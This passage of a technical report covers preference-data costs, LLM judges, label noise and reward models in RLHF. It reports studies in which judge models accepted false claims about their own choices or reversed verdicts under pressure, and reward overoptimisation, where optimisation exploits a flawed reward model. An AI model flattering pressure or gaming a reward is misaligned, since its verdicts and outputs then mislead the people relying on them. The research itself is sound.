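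Few teams have 64 raters ready to answer immediately. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes weekly deliveries as typical, and at that rate 313 rounds would take six years. A six-week contract would allow about six updates, each after more than 3,000 comparisons. Choosing so many pairs at once is less efficient because the ensemble may pick hundreds that address the same uncertainty, when a few answers would have resolved it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tried a compromise in which the first half of the comparisons were random, so that a team could prepare them in advance. This reduced waiting but performed worse than using the selection method throughout.

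Selected pairs may also be harder to judge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied how people read when comparing answers and found that annotators disagreed more when their reading paths were longer and looped back through the text. Suppose selection makes the running example's careful answers take 50% longer, so that they cost $7.50 instead of $5, and raises their flip rate from 0.20 to 0.30. Including the $1 item, each unit of information then costs 3.2 times as much. Selection would save money only if, before counting these effects, it reduced the number of labels by a factor of more than 3.2. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of selection for language models reported gains of two to five times.

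The resulting data may also be less useful for the next model, because preference data work best when they are "on-policy", or based on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert says the need for such data is not well documented, but notes that developers of well-known models collected preferences in many rounds, including 14 for Meta's Llama 2. Online training also outperformed offline training in the DeepMind study, which supports the case for on-policy data.

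Active selection ties the data even more closely to one moment, because it picks pairs that one reward model was uncertain about at the time. A later model may be uncertain about different pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* is somewhat reassuring, because new reward models did well when trained on pairs that a separate ensemble had chosen. But all the answers came from the same pool of 30 models, so the study didn't test whether the labels would still help with a new generation of outputs. A team that hopes to reuse its labels should probably include a good share of random comparisons, whose value doesn't depend on what one reward model was uncertain about.

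## Adding cheap labels from a model

A team that can't afford enough human answers can also have a language model judge the items. In full replacement, the model labels everything and people at most check a sample beforehand. In routing, the model labels everything and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. In statistical correction, people label a random sample, and the team uses their answers to correct the model's average over all the items. Routing suits training data, where the team wants each label to be right, and statistical correction suits win rates, where only the average matters.

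### What a model label costs

Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The comparison in the earlier cost estimate, a 50-word prompt with two 300-word answers, comes to about 870 tokens. Instructions and a short written justification might bring that to 2,000. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the model's judgement costs 1 cent. A person's wages for the same comparison came to $3.11, about 300 times as much.

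Prices vary so much between models, and change so quickly, that a team should redo this calculation with its provider's current rate. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or about 4 cents each. At the GPT-3.5 price in *CoAnnotating* (2023), 2,000 tokens cost 0.4 cents. More expensive models don't always give better labels. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) used four models to predict students' response times, then dropped the most expensive because it was no better than the others.

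A model can also give different verdicts on the same pair when asked twice. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out that one query is enough for some pairs, while others need many. Ten queries would cost only 10 cents at the price above, but repeating a query doesn't remove any bias in the model's verdicts.

### Correcting the model's average

Suppose the team has model labels on all N items and human labels on n of them, chosen at random. Its estimate of the human average is

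estimate = human average − α × (model average on the n items − model average on all N items)

where α is a weight that the team chooses. For example, raters might prefer model B on 53% of 1,000 items. The judging model prefers B on 58% of those items, but on only 55% of the full set of 20,000. This suggests that the random sample happened to favour B a little. With α = 0.5, the team subtracts half of the 3-point difference and reports 51.5%.

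The judging model's bias does not skew the estimate here. If the model gives B an extra 10 points everywhere, both of its averages rise by 10 points and the difference between them stays the same. With α = 1, the formula amounts to adding the average gap between human and model labels to the model's overall average, which gives 55 + (53 − 58), or 50%.

To choose α, write h for a human label and g for a model label. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

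[Var(h) − 2α Cov(h, g) + α² Var(g)] / n

This is smallest when α = Cov(h, g) / Var(g). Substituting that value gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(h) / n

where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. The team therefore needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels for the same precision. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of them, but a correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%.

Statisticians have long used this technique, called control variates, in simulations. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, generalises it to other quantities, such as Bradley–Terry scores. Both methods estimate what the raters would have answered, so they don't correct for differences between the raters and the target panel.

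### Human noise limits the saving

In the running example, suppose the two models being compared are tied and a judging model always matches the panel. The correlation between a person's answer and the judging model's label is then the match rate minus the flip rate, which is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 for quick answers and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 for careful ones. The saving is the square of the correlation, so even perfect labels from the judging model save only 9% with quick answers and 36% with careful ones.

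Even perfect model labels allow only a limited saving, because the team doesn't know that they are perfect and can check them only against raters' noisy answers. Model labels can account for differences between items, but they can't predict a rater's random slips. The largest possible saving is therefore the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. When the models being compared are nearly tied, that share is twice the agreement rate between raters, minus 1. Raters who agree 72% of the time, as in some early RLHF projects, would allow a saving of at most 44%.

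Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, analysed this limit. They write r for the correlation between an automatic score and the average human judgement of each item, and show that the variance is

[between-item variance × (1 − r²) + within-item variance] / n

They also proved that no unbiased method using the same information can have a lower worst-case variance. In their tests on summaries and answers to questions, the correction saved only 7–13% of the cost, partly because the automatic scores of the time mostly counted overlapping words and partly because raters disagreed. For the overall quality of summaries, raters' scores for the same summary varied as much as quality varied between summaries, so even a perfect automatic score would have saved only half the cost.

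When people edited each summary instead of rating it, and the score was how much of the text they changed, the within-item variance fell to 0.36 times the between-item variance. This raised the maximum saving to 74%. But edits cost $0.40 per summary and ratings only $0.15, so even with a perfect automatic score, the two methods would cost about the same for equal precision, if precision is measured relative to how much the summaries differ. Chaganty and colleagues note that changing the question also changes what the team is measuring.

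Language models have improved on those scores, though the measured savings are modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated win rates from votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's labels reduced the number of human votes needed by 12.2% on average. A much smaller reward model reduced it by 8.3%, and by 24.8% after training on votes about other chatbots. On MT-Bench, the largest reduction was 12.6%. Current models may correlate better with human votes, but the same limit applies to them.

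In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find when the correction is worth using. Gains became useful at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the correction helped as much as having roughly 1.5 times as many human labels. Arawjo advises against using the model when ρ² is below 0.2. By that standard, the perfect judge in the running example isn't quite good enough when the team uses careful answers, and is far too weak when it uses quick ones.

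Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study, on randomly chosen items. The team should use different items to write and adjust the judging model's instructions. Otherwise the model will look more accurate on the human-labelled items than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### Splitting the budget between people and models

The factor of 1 − ρ² assumes an unlimited supply of model labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for a limited number. If n* is the number of human labels the team would need without a model, it needs n human labels and N model labels such that

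1 / n* = (1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / N

In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 human ratings without model labels. With 2,000 model labels, 65 human ratings are enough. With 400, the formula gives 93. The study would need at least 60 human ratings however many model labels it used.

To find the cheapest combination, the team also needs the two prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a rule for this. If the team rescales the model's labels as above, the best share of items to send to people is

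share = √[(model cost / human cost) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²]

If the result is more than 1, the model isn't worth using. "Model cost" has to include everything the team pays for an item that only the model judges. In the running example, each item costs $1 to prepare, so with a 1-cent model label the model cost is $1.01. The table shows the cheapest plans for a 2-point margin with careful answers and a judging model that always matches the panel.

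| Plan | Human answers | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, $1 items | 6,669 | 6,669 | $40,017 |
| People and model, $1 items | 5,707 | 9,524 | About $38,200 |
| People only, free items | 6,669 | 6,669 | $33,347 |
| People and model, free items | 4,412 | About 74,000 | About $22,800 |

Using the model cuts the bill by 32% when items are free, but by only 5% when they cost $1 each, because the team has to pay for thousands of extra items for the model to label. A team with a large log of real prompts and cheap outputs can therefore save much more than one that pays specialists to write each prompt.

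The team can do even better if it knows where the model tends to be wrong. A second rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues sets the chance of asking a person about an item in proportion to the model's typical error on similar items, up to 100%. The team then divides each correction by that chance, so that the harder items don't count too much. In a test on Chatbot Arena comparisons, this approach needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate a win rate with a typical error of 5 points.

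That saving is much larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but the "expensive rater" in the test was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It judged each pair ten times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. The cheap rater was a smaller model trained to imitate it. People would have been noisier and harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing items by expected error gave little improvement over choosing them at random.

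Kim's calculations also suggest that targeting helps only when the model's reliability varies a lot between kinds of item. If ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, sending more of the second kind to people saves up to 12.9% of the human labels, but it saves barely 2% if the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

Public leaderboards need a further adjustment, because they often use earlier votes to decide which chatbots to compare next. Even so, votes can be too scarce to settle a ranking. In October 2026, the plausible ranks for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapted the correction by giving more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to be chosen. In simulations, the adapted method cut costs by up to 53%. They also proved that a leaderboard must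 keep sending some randomly chosen comparisons to people unless the judging model predicts every human vote perfectly, which no model can do because people's votes are partly random.

### Sending people the doubtful items

For training data, a team can have a model label the easy items and give people the ones it probably got wrong. *CoAnnotating* asked ChatGPT the same question in several wordings and treated inconsistent answers as a sign of uncertainty. This method misses mistakes the model makes consistently. For example, if the model prefers a well-laid-out answer about a rental contract under every wording, nobody will check that answer, even if it contains an invented clause.

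RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, looks for such mistakes by comparing each label with the pattern in the rest of the data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe the procedure:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair of outputs.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
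3. Where the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the team reverses the label without asking anyone. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, which it counts four times each, and on the model labels that look most reliable. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

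The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on OpenAI's summary comparisons. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. On the Anthropic data, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy on unseen pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summary data, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy 16 times as much as one given to a randomly chosen pair on the Anthropic data, and five times as much on the summary data.

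The Anthropic dataset has about 161,000 training pairs. At $3.11 per label, judging all of them would cost about $500,000, and judging 6% would cost about $30,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because doubtful pairs are likely to take longer to judge. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) acknowledges that research on routing usually assumes every item costs the same.

A more serious problem is that the experiment used no new human judgements. Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all the original labels, and reversed the 20–25% that conflicted with the model's predictions. This made the answers unusually easy for another reward model to learn, which helps explain accuracy near 90% on data where people agreed with one another only 63–77% of the time. A team starting a new project would have noisier answers and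 no full set of human labels to clean them with.

People also need to check more items than the model gets wrong, because no method finds every mistake. If a model labels 80% of items correctly, a perfect error detector would send only the other 20% to people. *ACT as Human* (2025), which had a model criticise its own labels, found that a budget equal to the model's error rate was too small on all six datasets tested. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in performance on four of them and narrowed it on the other two.

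### The case for replacing people

Supporters of full replacement can point to how often people disagree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued early on for using models as judges because human preferences are slow and costly to collect. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. If a second person is no more likely than the model to agree with the first, a team can reasonably ask why it should pay 300 times as much for that person's judgement.

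Xu and colleagues' results offer some support for replacing human labels with model labels in training. They trained a language model on each set of labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained model's outputs with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Training labels | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
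| GPT-4o, with randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The original human labels were barely better than GPT-4o's. With about 4,000 test prompts, chance could produce a 2-point gap, so neither difference is convincing. Human labels had a clear advantage on the Anthropic data only after a reward model had cleaned them. Another AI model judged the outputs, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences, so the comparison would be more persuasive if people had judged them instead.

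Replacing human raters with a model looks even more attractive in the running example. Suppose the judging model matches the panel 80% of the time, as careful raters do, and its errors favour neither of the models being compared. At 1 cent per label, $50,000 would cover about 49,500 items and give a margin of 0.73 points, compared with 1.79 points for careful raters' answers.

If the judging model's labels lean towards one side by more than about half a percentage point, its expected squared error is larger than that of the careful raters. Measuring a lean that small would require the panel's answers on about 31,000 items, which defeats the purpose of replacing people. Human raters can lean too, and checking them would cost just as much.

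### Shared biases and borrowed confidence

Language models often favour longer answers, confident answers, or whichever answer comes first, and they can have these biases even when they agree closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, statistical tests on uncorrected model scores gave the most false alarms when agreement with people was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference. With two-way labels, higher agreement reduced false alarms, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false-alarm rate could still be about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

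Adding more judging models helps only if they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues had 32 models label items from three language-reasoning tasks and compared the spread of their answers with that of many people. On the three tasks, all 32 together estimated the human distribution about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per item. They estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel's verdicts more varied and slightly more accurate.

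Models can also accept false statements about which answer they chose. Wu found that people rarely noticed when software swapped their chosen answer, then ran a similar test on fifteen models from eight developers. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers and explained its choices. Wu then told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

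Some models seem to have relied on their written explanations to spot the error. When Wu asked for only a choice in the first turn, without an explanation, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every error. Open disagreement was much more effective than a false statement. When Wu reported the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. This median covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled this part of the test for two others.

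These results don't show how accurate the models' first choices were, and they aren't directly comparable with the human results, because the models could still refer back to both answers. An ordinary judging program prompts the model once and records its verdict without challenging it. This weakness to pressure matters more if several models discuss an item before voting, or if the text they are judging includes claims that it is correct, as the confident answer about the rental contract might. Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their first choice had disagreed with the original human label, so pressure may have the most effect on the items where a second opinion would be most useful.

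## Training on noisy labels and checking the result

Some of the labels used to train a reward model are wrong, whether they come from people or models. Random errors do little harm up to a point. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from real preferences, so the reward model learns them too. If the test labels contain the same errors, the test won't show the damage.

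### How random flips shrink the scores

Random flips distort preferences in the same way they distort win rates. If the panel prefers one kind of answer on a share p of items, and raters flip the panel's choice with probability e, then raters prefer that kind of answer on a share e + (1 − 2e)p of items. A reward model that fits the labels well learns a score gap that matches this distorted share.

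| Panel's preference | Correct gap in score | Gap learned from careful labels (e = 0.20) | Gap learned from quick labels (e = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 1.31 | 0.59 |

The gaps stay in the same order but become smaller, and the largest ones shrink the most. Quick raters match the panel only 65% of the time, so their labels can't produce a gap above 0.62, however strong the panel's preference is.

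Random error in the estimate can reverse the order of two outputs when it is larger than the shrunken gap between them. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true gap is 0.20, perfect labels would give the wrong order less than 0.1% of the time. Quick labels reduce the gap to 0.06 but don't change the standard error, so they give the wrong order about 17% of the time. Collecting more labels lowers that rate by reducing the standard error.

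Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to pick the best output only has to rank outputs correctly. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores matters too, because training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of writing an output is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / penalty strength). Halving every gap therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength. A team could compensate by halving the penalty strength, but that wouldn't correct any wrong rankings.

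### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness experiment on people, measured this shrinkage. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average margin by which a model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one.

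The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The algebra above predicts 25% for nearly equal outputs and 19% for pairs with a 90% preference. The smaller model tolerated a little less error than predicted and the larger one tolerated more, so the formula is only a rough guide to how a real network behaves.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks as the labels do, fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were swapped, by 2.5 at 20% and by 4.5 at 30%. It fell by 17.4 points at 50%, where the training labels contain no information and the model could only guess. The 4.5 points lost at 30% were therefore about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Swapping 10% of the labels changed the model's ranking on 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the new rankings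 agreed with the test labels nearly as often as they disagreed.

Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best one. The reward model trained on unswapped labels served as the judge. The better the training labels, the more the chosen answer improved on an average one. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than a random pick, which was inevitable because those labels carry no information. More worryingly, every reward model, including that one, gave its own choices higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a team watching only the reward would have seen steady progress.

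In an earlier, seemingly more reassuring study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, although with 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. They explain the retained accuracy by noting that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it. On one dataset, the flips halved the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, presumably because the model had been overconfident before.

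The two studies found much the same thing, but Shen and colleagues report the ranking, while Wu emphasises the margin. Random flips damage the margin first and the ranking last. "Unaffected" is too generous, because a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because a wrong label on an obvious pair contradicts the rest of the data more sharply, and it would be worth repeating on another dataset. The experiment also exaggerates the errors tired raters would make. A rater who can't tell two close answers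 apart is still right half the time, but Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, as if all the raters had made the same mistake.

### Errors learned as preferences

Suppose raters choose an answer with a numbered list over one without it 65.5% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equal. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the list a bonus of 0.64. With that bonus, the reward model scores the answer with the list higher every time, even though raters preferred it only 65.5% of the time.

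The 65.5% comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. They then had a language model rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as structure or length. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. People judging the rewritten pairs mostly preferred structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority human judgement on only about 15% of pairs, so this preference was largely justified.

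The faults are clearer for jargon and vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs for each, although answers with jargon had won only 54.4% of the time in the training sample. These disagreement rates are rough because each feature was tested on 100 pairs, with three people judging each pair.

Showing answers in random order turns a rater's habit of choosing one side of the screen into random label flips. If the stronger model's answers always appear on the side that raters favour, the reward model learns to reward whatever else those answers have in common. Random order doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because raters with that bias favour the longer answer on whichever side it appears.

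*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters working under the same temporary conditions may shift their judgements in the same direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that the reward model will learn this shift. The paper presents this as a reason to audit data but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Some biases don't come from the labels. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about length, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher. Biases like this make up more of the score as the labels become less informative.

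### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the team knows the flip rate, it can correct the penalty that the reward model pays for each prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation, and the same algebra works for reward models:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

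The pair at the start of this report had scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The ordinary penalty was 0.37 if the rater preferred the first output and 1.17 if the rater preferred the second. With careful raters, the corrected penalties are 0.10 and 1.44. If the panel prefers the first output, 80% of careful raters' labels will match, and the average corrected penalty will be 0.37, the same as with perfect labels.

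With quick raters, the corrected penalties are −0.56 and 2.10. They still average 0.37, but they are much further apart, so training is noisier and needs more labels. Because the penalty can be negative, the model can keep lowering it on a pair by widening the gap without limit, so the team has to stop training early or restrain the scores in some other way. At a flip rate of 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

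Christiano's team avoided negative penalties in 2017 by building an error rate into the model's predictions. The team assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, which is a flip rate of 5%, so the predicted chance of any answer never fell below 5%. A single wrong label on an obvious pair could then add at most 3.0 to the penalty, whereas the ordinary penalty has no upper limit.

Soft labels are a simpler precaution. The team records an 80% chance that the first output is better, or the share of raters who chose it if several people judged the pair, instead of a definite win (a hard label). Training on a hard label widens the gap between the two outputs' scores indefinitely, while training on an 80% label stops at a gap of 1.39. This limit keeps a large model from memorising individual mistakes. Soft labels don't undo the shrinkage in score gaps that noise causes, and softening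 labels that are already noisy shrinks the gaps a second time.

All these methods are usually applied with one flip rate for every item, but people rarely flip labels at the same rate on every item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability depended on features of the item, such as its length. Ordinary direct preference optimisation lost accuracy quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while methods with a fixed correction held up moderately well. A method that learned a separate flip probability for each item did best throughout. The test favoured this method, since the flips followed the kind of pattern it was designed to learn.

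Another option is to replace the Bradley–Terry formula with an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an output had won its comparison, without using the other output as input. They simulated raters who made more mistakes on close pairs, then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the 40,000 labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that. Most of the agreement rates reported earlier imply that more than 10% of labels are wrong, so the classifier is worth trying, although both the labels and the final scores in this test came from larger reward models.

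### Leaving out suspicious labels

A team that doesn't know the flip rate can try to find the wrong labels and drop them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, SelectiveRM. It pairs labelled texts with the model's own predictions, looking for pairs where the label is close to the prediction and the labelled text is close in meaning to the text the prediction was made for. The method only has to pair a set fraction of the data, so the labels that fit worst with similar texts drop out.

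The researchers also used a standard error-finding program to estimate how many labels are wrong in public datasets. It flagged 39% of Anthropic's data, 48% of a dataset built from Reddit votes and 3.6% of HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The first two figures are probably far too high. The program examined 321,600 Anthropic samples, exactly twice the number of comparisons Wu used, which suggests that it treated every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad. If so, the "bad" label on a good answer that lost to a better one would look like a mistake.

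Filtering has the same weakness as removing dissenting raters. If most raters missed the invented clause in the rental contract, the filter will remove the correct labels.

### Using a few clean labels to correct many noisy ones

The team can do better if it pays for careful judgements on a small part of the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, describe a method for yes-or-no labels on single outputs, such as a user's thumbs up or down:

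1. Experts supply clean labels for 5% of the training data.
2. A small network estimates two flip rates for every noisy item, one for good outputs marked as bad (μ) and one for bad outputs marked as good (ν).
3. The method uses these rates to work back from each noisy label to a corrected one, then compares the corrected labels with the clean labels on similar texts. It adjusts the rates until the two match as closely as possible.
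4. The reward model trains on the noisy labels, with a penalty corrected by each item's own flip rates.

The correction in the third step is

corrected label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both error rates are 0.2, the correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.33 and a recorded 0 to −0.33. For a good output, 80% of labels are 1 and 20% are 0, so the corrected labels average 1.

The researchers compared the method with about 20 others on three datasets. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

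| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected penalty, one flip rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the benefit came from letting the flip rate differ between items. Clean labels added less than one might expect, since SelectiveRM came fairly close to CleanRM without any. However, two older methods made smaller errors on average than CleanRM on all three datasets.

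The corrected reward models also gave better results in training. An 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.665 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

These results may not carry over to real raters. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels, and the researchers created the noise by flipping the remaining labels at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. Such rates vary smoothly with the text, which makes them easier to estimate than real people's mistakes. The method also doesn't yet handle comparisons.

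For a dataset the size of HelpSteer, with about 28,000 ratings, 5% is about 1,400 careful labels, which would cost $7,000 at the running example's $5 an answer. In a test on UltraFeedback, the improvement levelled off at about three-fifths of the clean set, or 3% of the data. The careful labels have to come from people who represent the target function, because the method treats them as the truth. If hurried raters supply them, the method will correct the other labels towards their view.

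A team that knows what the bias is can add training examples to counteract it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on pairs in which the response altered to be padded, vague or full of jargon was marked as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and the gap between how often models and people preferred the altered responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The method costs little because a language model writes the pairs, but about a third of the reward models' verdicts were still wrong.

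### Pushing a flawed reward model too hard

A reward model's mistakes do more harm as training continues, because optimisation finds more of the outputs that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against them. The scores that the smaller models gave to outputs kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

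For picking the best of n answers, they found that the true gain follows

gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the starting model would write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the best choice were n = 64, the whole gain would vanish only at about n = 900,000. Picking from a list is therefore a gentle way to use a flawed reward model. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model, so a team is more likely to overshoot.

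Random error explains part of the gap between a reward model's score and true quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, an output that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. Noise of this kind makes the score overstate the improvement, but it never makes true quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so the reward model's errors must also have been worse on the unusual outputs that optimisation finds.

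More data helped in their experiments and reduced the difference between the two scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

Aouad and colleagues show how much optimisation a given amount of data justifies. In their theory, the achievable gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A team gives up possible improvement if it optimises less than the data support, and risks exploiting errors if it optimises more. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. A team still has to find the starting point by experiment, because the theory includes an unknown constant for how well comparisons on one prompt carry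 over to another.

### Why noisy test labels hide improvements

The team finds out whether any of this worked by testing the reward model on pairs it hasn't seen. If the test labels have flip rate e and the raters' errors are unrelated to the model's, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

A reward model that is right 75% of the time scores 57.5% against quick raters' labels, where e = 0.35. One that is right 80% of the time scores 59%, so the noise reduces a 5-point improvement to 1.5 points. A perfect model would score 65%.

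This also applies to Wu's results. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original Anthropic labels were already wrong. If so, the 4.5-point fall measured with 30% of the labels swapped was really about 6 points.

A small test set judged by the panel is usually cheaper than a large noisy one. Suppose the two reward models disagree on 15% of items, with the better model right on 10% and the other right on 5%. Only these items help to identify the better model, which is right on two-thirds of them. By the earlier formula for finding the better of two models, the panel has to judge about 95 disagreements, from a pool of about 630 items. Quick labels would require about 1,050 disagreements, from a pool of about 7,000. At $1 per item and $1 per quick label, the quick test costs about $8,100. The panel's test is cheaper if each panel judgement costs less than $78.

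There is even more reason to use the panel when raters share a mistake. In the earlier example, a confident tone misled quick raters on a quarter of the items. A reward model that always predicted their most popular answer would be wrong on that quarter but would score 80% on their labels. A perfect reward model would score 65% on the same labels, so the team would discard it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns of the same problem with biased noise in test data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that training the language model and judging its outputs doesn't avoid the problem if those judgements also rely on ordinary human approval.

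*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), a study outside reward modelling, looked for wrong labels in data on 870,514 apps and removed or reversed the suspicious ones before training. The model's measured performance never rose above its starting level. One reason was that all three detection methods agreed on fewer than 1% of the apps. The other was that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels and contained the same errors, so some of the model's corrections counted as mistakes.

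A reward model's accuracy, even if measured perfectly, only partly predicts how well it will work in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive relationship between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests that one reason is that public tests may contain outputs very different from those the language model writes during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its test strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

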